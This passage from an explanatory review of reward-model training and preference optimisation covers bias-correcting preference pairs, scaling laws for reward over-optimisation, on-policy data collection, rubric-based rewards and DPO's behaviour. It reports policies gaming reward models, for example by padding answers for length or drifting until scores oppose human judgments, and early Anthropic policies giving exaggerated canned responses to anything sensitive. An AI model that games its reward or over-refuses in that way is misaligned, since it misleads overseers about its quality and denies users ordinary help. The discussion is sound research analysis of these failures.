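| Reinforcement learning, reward model with examples but no first stage | 60.8 |
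| Reinforcement learning, full POLAR | 63.2 |

Using the examples to score the policy's own answers helped, but copying them didn't. The first stage, learning to tell policies apart, added another 2.4 points, or 3.2 points with reward models of 1.8 billion parameters.

The need for examples is also a limitation. Researchers must have a good answer to every training instruction, and a policy could get a low score for an answer that is better than the example but very different from it.

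### Adding comparisons in which the stronger writer loses

If one writer wins too often, researchers can add comparisons in which that writer loses. Suppose a stronger model beats a weaker one in 750 of 1,000 comparisons. Adding 500 comparisons that the stronger model loses leaves it with 750 wins out of 1,500, so knowing the writer no longer helps to predict the winner. But it is hard to get bad answers from the stronger model that still have its usual style.

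Park and colleagues did this by changing the instruction. Given an instruction such as the one for the bear story, GPT-4 wrote a similar one with a different meaning, perhaps about a bear who befriends a crab. GPT-4 then answered the new instruction, and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the original. Sometimes the team used an answer from an existing dataset instead of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's story might be better written, but it would be rejected because it answered the wrong instruction.

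The team also made pairs in which GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus had put deliberate errors in the rejected answer. It discarded pairs that two other models both judged correctly as too easy. That left 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 with deliberate errors. The team added these to about 268,000 existing preference examples and trained a judge model with 8 billion parameters.

On LLMBar, a test with many attractive answers that don't follow the instruction, the judge's accuracy was 81.4% with the off-topic pairs and 67.2% without them. On a set of ordinary human preferences, leaving them out made almost no difference (80.5% and 80.1%). The drop on LLMBar probably exaggerates the benefit of these pairs, because the benchmark's creators built some of its questions with the same method.

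The new pairs also helped an existing reward model. Its accuracy on the hard chat questions in RewardBench rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, although its accuracy on the easier ones fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. In the team's own small test of biases, the model got 14 of 17 length questions right, up from 7. But on questions where the wrong answer repeated a familiar fact or saying, it got only 7 of 12 right, down from 11.

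Park and colleagues warn that their dataset introduces a bias in the opposite direction and should only supplement other data. This could happen if researchers added 1,000 comparisons instead of 500 to the earlier example. The stronger model would then win only 750 of 2,000 comparisons, and a reward model that used authorship alone would score the weaker model's answers 0.51 points higher.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the off-topic method in *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each instruction and answered the original, while the stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 answered the rewritten one to produce the bad answer. The team found that the stronger model had to write the bad answer, because otherwise the pairs were too easy for the reward model. They also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, as Park and colleagues had done, but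 had no success.

The full dataset had 82,000 pairs, including about 46,000 from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. The team's ablations of the reward model compared different base models, so the OffsetBias experiments are better evidence for the effect of the pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that smaller reward models' scores depended more on style and larger ones' more on overall quality. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. Specially built pairs may therefore be less necessary for a larger reward model.

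Researchers can also change how much each existing pair counts, without writing new answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on a benchmark and then reweighted the pairs. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the benchmark's hard questions, where style favours the wrong answer, and overall accuracy held steady. Accuracy fell on some of the safety questions, and the team traced this drop to a small class of training pairs. Weights from a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters also worked for the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, and partly for a Llama model.

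## Why does a reward model need answers from the policy it will train?

A reward model's scores are most reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like its training data, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model.

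### Why the scores become less reliable

Suppose the bear stories in a dataset run from 100 to 300 words, and annotators usually prefer the longer ones because they leave less out. A reward model could learn to add 1 point for every 100 words, which would work well on that dataset. But the policy can then raise its score by writing longer stories. If they reach 1,000 words, the reward model scores them 7 points above the longest stories it trained on, even if annotators would find them padded. The dataset had no stories that long, so its comparisons could not have corrected the rule.

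Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length to illustrate the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

A reward model will overrate some answers in a fixed set and underrate others. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, including the overrated ones, so the errors that matter most become more common. Any method that learns from a fixed dataset faces a similar difficulty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists the mismatch between the available data and the policy to be learned as a fundamental challenge.

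A reward model can also face a shift before reinforcement learning begins, if its training answers came from writers other than the policy. For *Llama 2*, Meta tested SteamSHP-XL, a reward model from the researchers who released the Stanford forum dataset. It picked the preferred answer 75.7% of the time on forum comments but only 52.8% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, in which versions of Llama 2 had written the answers. Part of the drop has other causes, because Meta's comparisons were hard even for its own reward model, which got 63.2% right, and forum voters and Meta's annotators judged by different standards.

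### What happened when researchers optimised harder

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the reward model stopped being useful. They used PPO with different KL penalties to train a range of policies against an early reward model from their summarisation project. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references.

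Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, annotators' preference for them fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with annotators' preferences.

One of the over-optimised policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Its summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence averaged at least 5.2 per token. At that average, the policy gave a typical token about 180 times the probability that the supervised model did. The reward model's training data contained no summaries like this policy's.

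Over-optimisation also affects metrics that are not trained. When the team used best-of-N sampling to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they picked summaries using the reward models.

### How over-optimisation scales

Measuring this effect for hundreds of policies with human judgments would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these reward models and tracked the gold score.

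They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. For best-of-N sampling, the curve was d × (a − b d). In both cases, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly the gain disappears.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score under reinforcement learning rises to 1.36 at d = 2.7, then falls back to 0 at d = 7.4, where the policy is no better than when it started. Meanwhile, the score from the reward model used in training keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results well when they raised N to 60,000.

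Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could move further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times gave none.

In these experiments, the KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. It did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance, and it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. But the penalty can only limit how far the policy moves, and does not correct the reward model's errors on distant answers.

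The team distinguishes noise in the scores from errors on answers outside the reward model's training distribution. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of each predicted gain is real, but under simple assumptions about the noise, quality still rises with the score. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls. The team attributes the fall mainly to errors on answers outside the training distribution.

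New comparisons should reduce the second kind of error. If researchers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the predicted result is

gold score = d × (a − b ln d + b ln k)

In the example, a policy gains nothing if it moves 7.4 in one round, but gains 5.1 if it covers the same distance in four. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because otherwise adding rounds could improve a policy without limit. Gao and colleagues did not test it with repeated rounds.

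Their results date from 2022, and the gold score came from a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods' results when GPT-4 judged win rates to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes the 2022 study as its closest experimental predecessor, but notes that the earlier study found no explicit law for the effect of dataset size.

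### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic applied this remedy. Annotators chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. Anthropic collected three sets of these helpfulness comparisons, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters. The last column shows how often the final reward model picked the annotators' choice on held-out data.

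| Source of the replies | Comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Initial model, best of several samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

Anthropic collected the third set over about five weeks. Roughly once a week, it added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and gave that policy to the annotators. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so Anthropic gave annotators several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

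The team expected new data to help because its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. To measure this, it had split an earlier dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models' scores showed similar progress for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust.

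In the main results, annotators clearly preferred the policy trained with the new data, but that policy also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. To control for these differences, the team compared two policies trained with the same settings, one using about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies and the other using about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. Annotators again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

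The mixture did better in the test, but the current policy's replies may not have been the reason. A third of the mixture was the initial model's best samples, which may have helped just as much. Bai and colleagues also think their annotators probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have had better labels.

Even with new replies, the reward model still predicted larger gains than annotators reported. The team traced a significant part of this gap to differences between the conversations used in training and those annotators had with the finished models. A reward model can therefore be unreliable on unfamiliar instructions, even when it has been trained on the policy's recent answers.

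Anthropic's harmlessness data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two, so the conversations kept getting worse, and the reward model learned mostly what to avoid. Trained against this reward model, some early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These policies already had harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the data, where the reward model had few comparisons to learn from. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness instructions in training.

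Meta used a similar procedure for *Llama 2* in 2023. Annotators wrote an instruction and compared two answers from different versions of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each round of training, it collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a changed policy.

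Meta reports that both the reward models and the chat models improved as it collected more batches. But each batch made the dataset larger as well as more recent, and Meta also changed its training method during this time, so the improvement doesn't show how much the recent answers mattered.

Meta also kept the open preference datasets that it had used to train its first reward models, even though other models or people had written the answers. It saw no harm from them later on, and suggests that they might even make the reward model harder to exploit.

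Meta had a related problem when it trained the policy only on the newest answers. In the early rounds, it fine-tuned the model on answers chosen by best-of-N sampling from the latest version. RLHF-V3 was trained only on answers from RLHF-V2 and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and says this fixed the problem. These answers were used to train the policy and were not part of the comparisons, but the result is another reason to add new answers to the old ones instead of replacing them.

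The same idea appears in recent training without annotators. *CAFE* (2026) uses one 7-billion-parameter model as both a search agent and the critic that gives it feedback. Training alternates 100 steps of reinforcement learning with one update on preference pairs drawn from the agent's own attempts. This cycle repeats five times to keep the feedback in line with the changing policy.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

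A reward model can't be accurate everywhere, so dataset builders need to know which errors do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors among the best answers dominate the result.

Their theorem ranks all the answers that the starting policy might give to an instruction by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model's scores also run evenly from 0 to 1 but may put the answers in the wrong order. Since the best possible policy under the KL penalty weights an answer with score u by e^(u/β), the average true quality of its answers is

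average quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of an answer that the reward model scores u. This average is also the policy's win rate against the starting policy.

With β = 0.2, the top-scoring answer gets about 12 times the weight of the median answer and 148 times the weight of the worst. The top tenth of answers gets 40% of the total weight, and the bottom half gets less than 8%.

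The table applies the formula to three reward models. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order of the worse half, and one reverses the order of the better half. The KL divergence depends only on β, so the three policies in each row have moved equally far from the starting policy.

| β | KL divergence | Correct order | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
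| 0.5 | 0.15 | 65.7% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 55.0% |

Each of the two faulty reward models ranks half of the answers wrongly. Errors in the worse half do little harm and stop mattering as optimisation gets stronger. When the errors are in the better half, the win rate first rises and then falls, as in over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward model comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL if it ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly.

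The theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. Real reward models can break this assumption by favouring length or a particular author. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

An answer that the starting policy would never write has no weight in the formula, however well the reward model scores it. The reward model's accuracy therefore matters most on the policy's best answers, which are rare in ordinary samples. A stronger model can easily supply excellent answers, but a reward model trained on them may not score the weaker policy's best answers accurately.

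### Training on a stronger model's answers

Zhang and colleagues tested this transfer on about 5,000 medical questions. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each question, the team sampled two answers from this policy before training, two from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or two from each. GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair, and the team trained one reward model on its choices for each of these three setups. They then trained the policy against each reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

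The team had GPT-4.1 compare the resulting policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The team also scored the policies' answers on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses criteria written by experts.

| Answers used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| The policy's own | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
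| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Gemini's answers were better than the policy's own, but the reward model trained on them improved this policy less. It still produced 73% of the gain in win rate and 82% of the gain in HealthBench score that came from the reward model trained on the policy's own answers.

The reward model had probably learned distinctions between Gemini's answers that didn't help it rank the weaker policy's answers. Gemini's answers may also have been close in quality, which would have made GPT-4.1's choices less reliable. The reward model could not have failed by learning to recognise Gemini's writing, because both answers in each pair came from the same model.

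Using both kinds of answer raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues infer that the Gemini pairs trained the reward model to favour superficial features that an AI judge rates highly. This is plausible, because GPT-4.1 both labelled the training data and judged the win rates, so a policy could do well by learning which features GPT-4.1 favours. But the mixed dataset was also twice as large, and the team did not test 10,000 pairs of the policy's own answers.

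The differences are small given that the experiment reports only one result per condition. With about 1,000 test questions, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The paper also gives two HealthBench scores for its supervised baseline, 0.2999 and 0.3094, so a difference of 0.01 may mean little. The reward models made ten passes over their training data, although InstructGPT's developers found that theirs overfitted after one. Repeated passes might harm some of these datasets more than others.

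The team collected the policy's own answers from its starting version and did not collect more as training changed the policy. The experiment so compares two sources of initial data and doesn't measure the benefit of repeated collection.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have trained good reward models on other models' answers, with up to 20 million examples. A reward model may need more examples when the answers come from other models, which matters most in specialised fields where data is scarce.

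### What this suggests about human-written answers

This experiment used no human-written answers, so it doesn't directly measure their effect. The general explanation should still apply. If the differences between better and worse human-written answers are not the ones that separate the policy's better and worse answers, a reward model trained on the human-written answers will have learned the wrong distinctions.

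With answers written by people, the effect could be larger or smaller than with Gemini's. A doctor's medical answers might differ more from Qwen's than Gemini's do, because language models share many habits of style. But people's answers also vary more in quality than a single strong model's, and some might contain the same errors as the policy's. Comparisons that include those answers could teach a reward model something useful about the policy.

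Bai and colleagues report a failure in the opposite direction, in which reward models trained only on models' answers had to score human-written ones. Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other gives a confident explanation with wrong numbers of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the confident one, and the team suggests that human text may have been too unfamiliar for them. The example doesn't prove that a change from model to human text can mislead a reward model, because it was the worst case in the test set and annotators who rarely check facts might have taught the reward models the same preference.

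### Turning strong answers into grading rubrics

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to use strong answers without training a reward model on them. A language model compares the answers and writes a rubric for each instruction, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. During reinforcement learning, another model checks the policy's answer against each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria. A criterion about medical content should apply equally well to Gemini's answers and Qwen's, whatever their style.

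In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. The first rubric gave points for naming the likely cause, a blood clot behind the eyes, and for calling it an emergency. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared them and revised the rubric, adding, among other things, a requirement that the answer call for an urgent scan. Under the revised rubric, one answer scored 25 out of 27 and the other scored 22.

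The team repeated this step several times for each instruction. Each time, they scored all the available answers with the current rubric, took the top two, and used GPT-4.1 to look for differences between them. This made the rubric more precise about the best answers, where accuracy matters most according to the theorem.

The table shows results from training the same Qwen policy with different rubrics. The weaker Gemini model is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the 16 models in the last row include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

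| Training | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| Rubrics written from the instruction alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair from the weaker Gemini model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from a pool of 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

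Refining rubrics with better and more varied answers improved them, and the best ones clearly beat the reward model trained on the policy's own answers (26.8% and 0.304). So answers from other models can help a great deal if researchers extract criteria from them. In longer training runs, policies trained with the simplest rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

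The team also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers. Agreement rose from 40.3% for the rubrics written from the instruction alone to 49.2% with four Gemini pairs. These figures are low partly because the team counted every tie as an error. The more varied pool reached 47.9%, even though it produced the better policy, so agreement on strong answers doesn't explain all of the improvement.

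The comparison with ordinary reward models is also uneven. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and a smaller version applied them, whereas the reward model had 8 billion parameters and learned from a few thousand simple choices. Even when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics without seeing any answers, the policy trained on them scored nearly as high on HealthBench as the one trained with that reward model, so much of the method's strength probably comes from GPT-4.1's medical knowledge. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them.

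In principle, the same procedure could use answers written by people. An expert's answer could contribute a criterion, such as the need for an urgent scan, without the reward depending on how the expert writes. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only where a checkable list can capture what makes an answer good. They excluded creative writing and other open-ended requests from the general instructions they selected by hand, so the method is untested on requests like the bear story.

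## Does the source matter when the policy learns directly from the pairs?

PPO trains the policy on new answers it writes, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO) usually uses only the answers already in the dataset. The source of those answers could therefore matter even more for DPO. Experiments from 2024 mostly found that DPO and similar methods work best on answers the policy wrote itself. In 2025, researchers also got good results with answers from other models, including some weaker than the one being trained.

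### What the DPO loss does

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 from the KL-penalised reward used in standard RLHF. The formula for the best policy under that reward also works backwards, so any policy implies a score for each answer:

implied score = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for the instruction

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before DPO. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and gives the DPO loss for a pair:

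loss = −log sigmoid(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal force. The force shrinks as the policy separates the two answers more clearly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. With β = 0.1:

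| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.693 |
| 22,000 times more likely | 22,000 times less likely | 0.127 |
| 22,000 times less likely | 11 trillion times less likely | 0.127 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but only one makes the chosen answer more likely. The factors look extreme because they apply to whole answers. For 200-token answers, the last row corresponds to an average drop in probability of only 5% per token for the chosen answer and 14% for the rejected one.

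### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. An example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens. Suppose a model can write only three bear stories. Story A leaves the bear stranded, B covers every event in a flat list, and C is a decent story. The model represents B as halfway between A and C, and it starts by writing each story a third of the time. In every pair in the dataset, B is chosen over A.

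Training moves the model away from A and towards B, and C's probability rises the most because C lies further in the same direction. With β = 1, when the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313, the model writes A 9% of the time, B 24% and C 67%. The model has improved even though B, the chosen story, has become less likely.

The same mechanism can also make the model worse. If C, the story beyond B, were an even longer and flatter list, the model would now write C most of the time. The loss would be the same, because neither version of C appears in the data.

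Experiments with language models show both patterns. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers during DPO training. Both fell for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

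The team suggests that the UltraFeedback answers were easier to separate because they came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and that the larger model had more capacity to separate them. In a smaller artificial problem, the chosen answers became more likely when the dataset was small and less likely when it was large. In the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback experiments, imitating only the chosen answers made both the chosen and rejected answers more likely, presumably because the two answers in a pair have much in common.

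### When a person wrote the chosen answer

Suppose a person wrote the chosen bear story and the policy wrote the rejected one, and both are 200 tokens long. The policy gives the person's tokens a typical probability of 5% and its own tokens 40%. The human story therefore has a probability of about 1 in 10^260, compared with 1 in 10^80 for the policy's story. If DPO makes the human story 22,000 times more likely, its probability is still only about 1 in 10^256.

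The policy will never write either story again word for word, so the effect of training depends on how it carries over to the stories the policy does write. DPO trains the probability of each token in the human story given the human tokens before it. The policy seldom reaches those points when writing alone, because it would have chosen different words earlier. Its own rejected story is typical of its writing, so lowering that story's probability changes its behaviour more directly. The pair therefore gives a strong signal about what to stop writing and a weaker one about what to write instead.

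Researchers can reduce this problem by first fine-tuning the policy on the human answers, which makes similar text more likely before DPO starts. They can also add an imitation term that raises the loss if the chosen answer becomes less likely. This term is a bad idea when both answers are poor, because it trains the policy to copy the less poor one.

Collecting fresh rejected answers from the policy doesn't remove the dependence on the human text. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified version of DPO in which high-quality chosen answers stay fixed and the policy keeps supplying new rejected ones. They show that training this way essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. SPIN uses the same setup, which is consistent with its inability to go beyond its demonstrations.

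### The case for the policy's own answers

Tajwar and colleagues asked when it helps to sample new answers from the policy during training. They used artificial tasks in which they controlled which answers were best. In one task, the shortest answers were best, and the starting policy rarely produced them. In another, the best answers were of average length for the dataset, which the policy already produced often.

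The team varied how many answers it sampled before updating the policy. Frequently sampling small batches kept the training data close to the current policy, while large batches became outdated as the policy changed. Fresher data gave faster learning and better results for short answers but made little difference for answers of average length. The advantage of fresher data was larger when the team skewed the preference data so that 95% of its answers were cut short, which made them unlike the starting policy's answers.

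The researchers also tried DPO on fresh answers, sampling several from the policy, scoring them with a reward model and training on the resulting pairs. In the tasks that rewarded short answers, this version learned faster than ordinary DPO and PPO and ended with better results. When the best answers were already common, all the methods did about equally well. A fixed dataset may therefore be enough if a policy only needs to write its usual good answers more often.

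Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four preference datasets, covering Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model to predict the preferences, treated its judgments as the truth, and used it to relabel every pair.

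In offline training, one policy learned directly from these pairs. In online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new answers from a second policy as that policy changed. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios. The online policy got no extra information from the large model, but it reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

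The team then tested several explanations:

- The online policy might have seen more varied answers. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the result. This barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. The data were the same as in the online run, so the order mattered. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.
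- The original answers might have been too weak. The team generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. A policy trained offline on these stronger answers improved only slightly on its starting point.
- The policies might have been too small. The gap narrowed with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters but did not close.

Another experiment paired answers from different stages of online training. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairs with answers from two later stages helped less, even though the answers differed clearly in quality, because both were far from what the starting policy would write.

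This also explains why the original datasets were hard to beat. Before the comparison, the team had fine-tuned the starting policy on all the answers in those datasets, chosen and rejected, so the offline data were already close to on-policy at the start. The online advantage therefore came largely from sampling new answers from the policy as it changed.

Offline policies became better at telling the chosen answer from the rejected one, reaching 60% to 70% accuracy on their training pairs. The online policies stayed below about 50% on the same pairs but wrote better answers. Accuracy also had little relation to win rate among the offline runs. Every method made the dataset's chosen answers less likely, and offline training reduced their likelihood most sharply. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that a policy is writing better answers.

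These models were small even in 2024, and the team did not test the strongest models of the time.

### Coverage

Song and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh samples in terms of coverage. A dataset covers a policy if it contains enough of every kind of answer the policy might write. They measure this by dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the process that produced the data, then taking the largest ratio. If that process produces an answer once in a million samples and the policy always writes it, the ratio is a million.

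Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some limit C for every policy, so every possible answer must have a probability of at least 1/C in the data. Local coverage is a much weaker condition, because the limit must hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

The argument assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers in the dataset. Suppose it writes a decent story half the time, a flat list half the time, and a page of repeated words never. Annotators prefer the decent story to the list 73% of the time. With β = 1, these two policies have exactly the same DPO loss:

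| Answer | Reference | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent story | 50% | 73% | 7.3% |
| Flat list | 50% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Repeated words | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Both policies write the decent story 2.7 times as often as the list, and the loss measures only that ratio. But the second policy has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, because it writes something the reference never writes. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but it applies that penalty only to the answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that this failure can occur even when the implied scores for those answers are almost exactly right.

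PPO calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it would penalize a page of repeated words as soon as the policy wrote one. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. Local coverage is then enough to limit how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy. PPO still depends on the reward model, whose scores can be wrong on unfamiliar answers.

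A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so in practice the ratio is huge rather than infinite. The guarantee for DPO is still useless, because the possible shortfall grows in proportion to C. But the shared weights in a real network can help, as in the example where the decent story gained probability without appearing in any pair.

The team tested a remedy called HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on new samples from the policy. These samples don't need labels. The table shows results on Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

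| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gains of 4 and 6 points came without new judgments, which suggests that part of the benefit of on-policy data comes from constraining the policy. HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's.

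Tang and colleagues concluded that coverage, by which they meant the variety of answers in the dataset, couldn't alone explain the gap they found. That is compatible with Song and colleagues' argument. Tang and colleagues' offline policy trained on varied answers but never sampled its own, and under Song and colleagues' argument such a policy can still drift where the data are sparse.

### Weak answers can improve a stronger model

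Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from pairs written by unrelated weaker models, which suggests that the answers don't have to be close to the policy's own. They propose that the policy can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it would write.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers took a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it on answers with two or three.

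| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation made the model use fewer headings, closer to the number in its examples. DPO taught it that more headings were better, and it went far beyond anything in the data, turning nearly every word into a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can exaggerate a small difference in style to an absurd degree.

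The larger experiments used the 8-billion-parameter supervised version of Tülu 3, an open model. The original Tülu 3 preference data used answers from strong models with up to about 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the answers. Geng and colleagues replaced these answers with ones from two small models and always labelled the answer from the larger of the two as chosen. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

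| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several strong models | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models matched the original data, and the trained model scored about 6 points higher than the model that wrote the chosen answers. Even pairs from models far weaker than Tülu raised the score by 2 points. The same method matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, another open model (55.0 and 54.8).

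The team then trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

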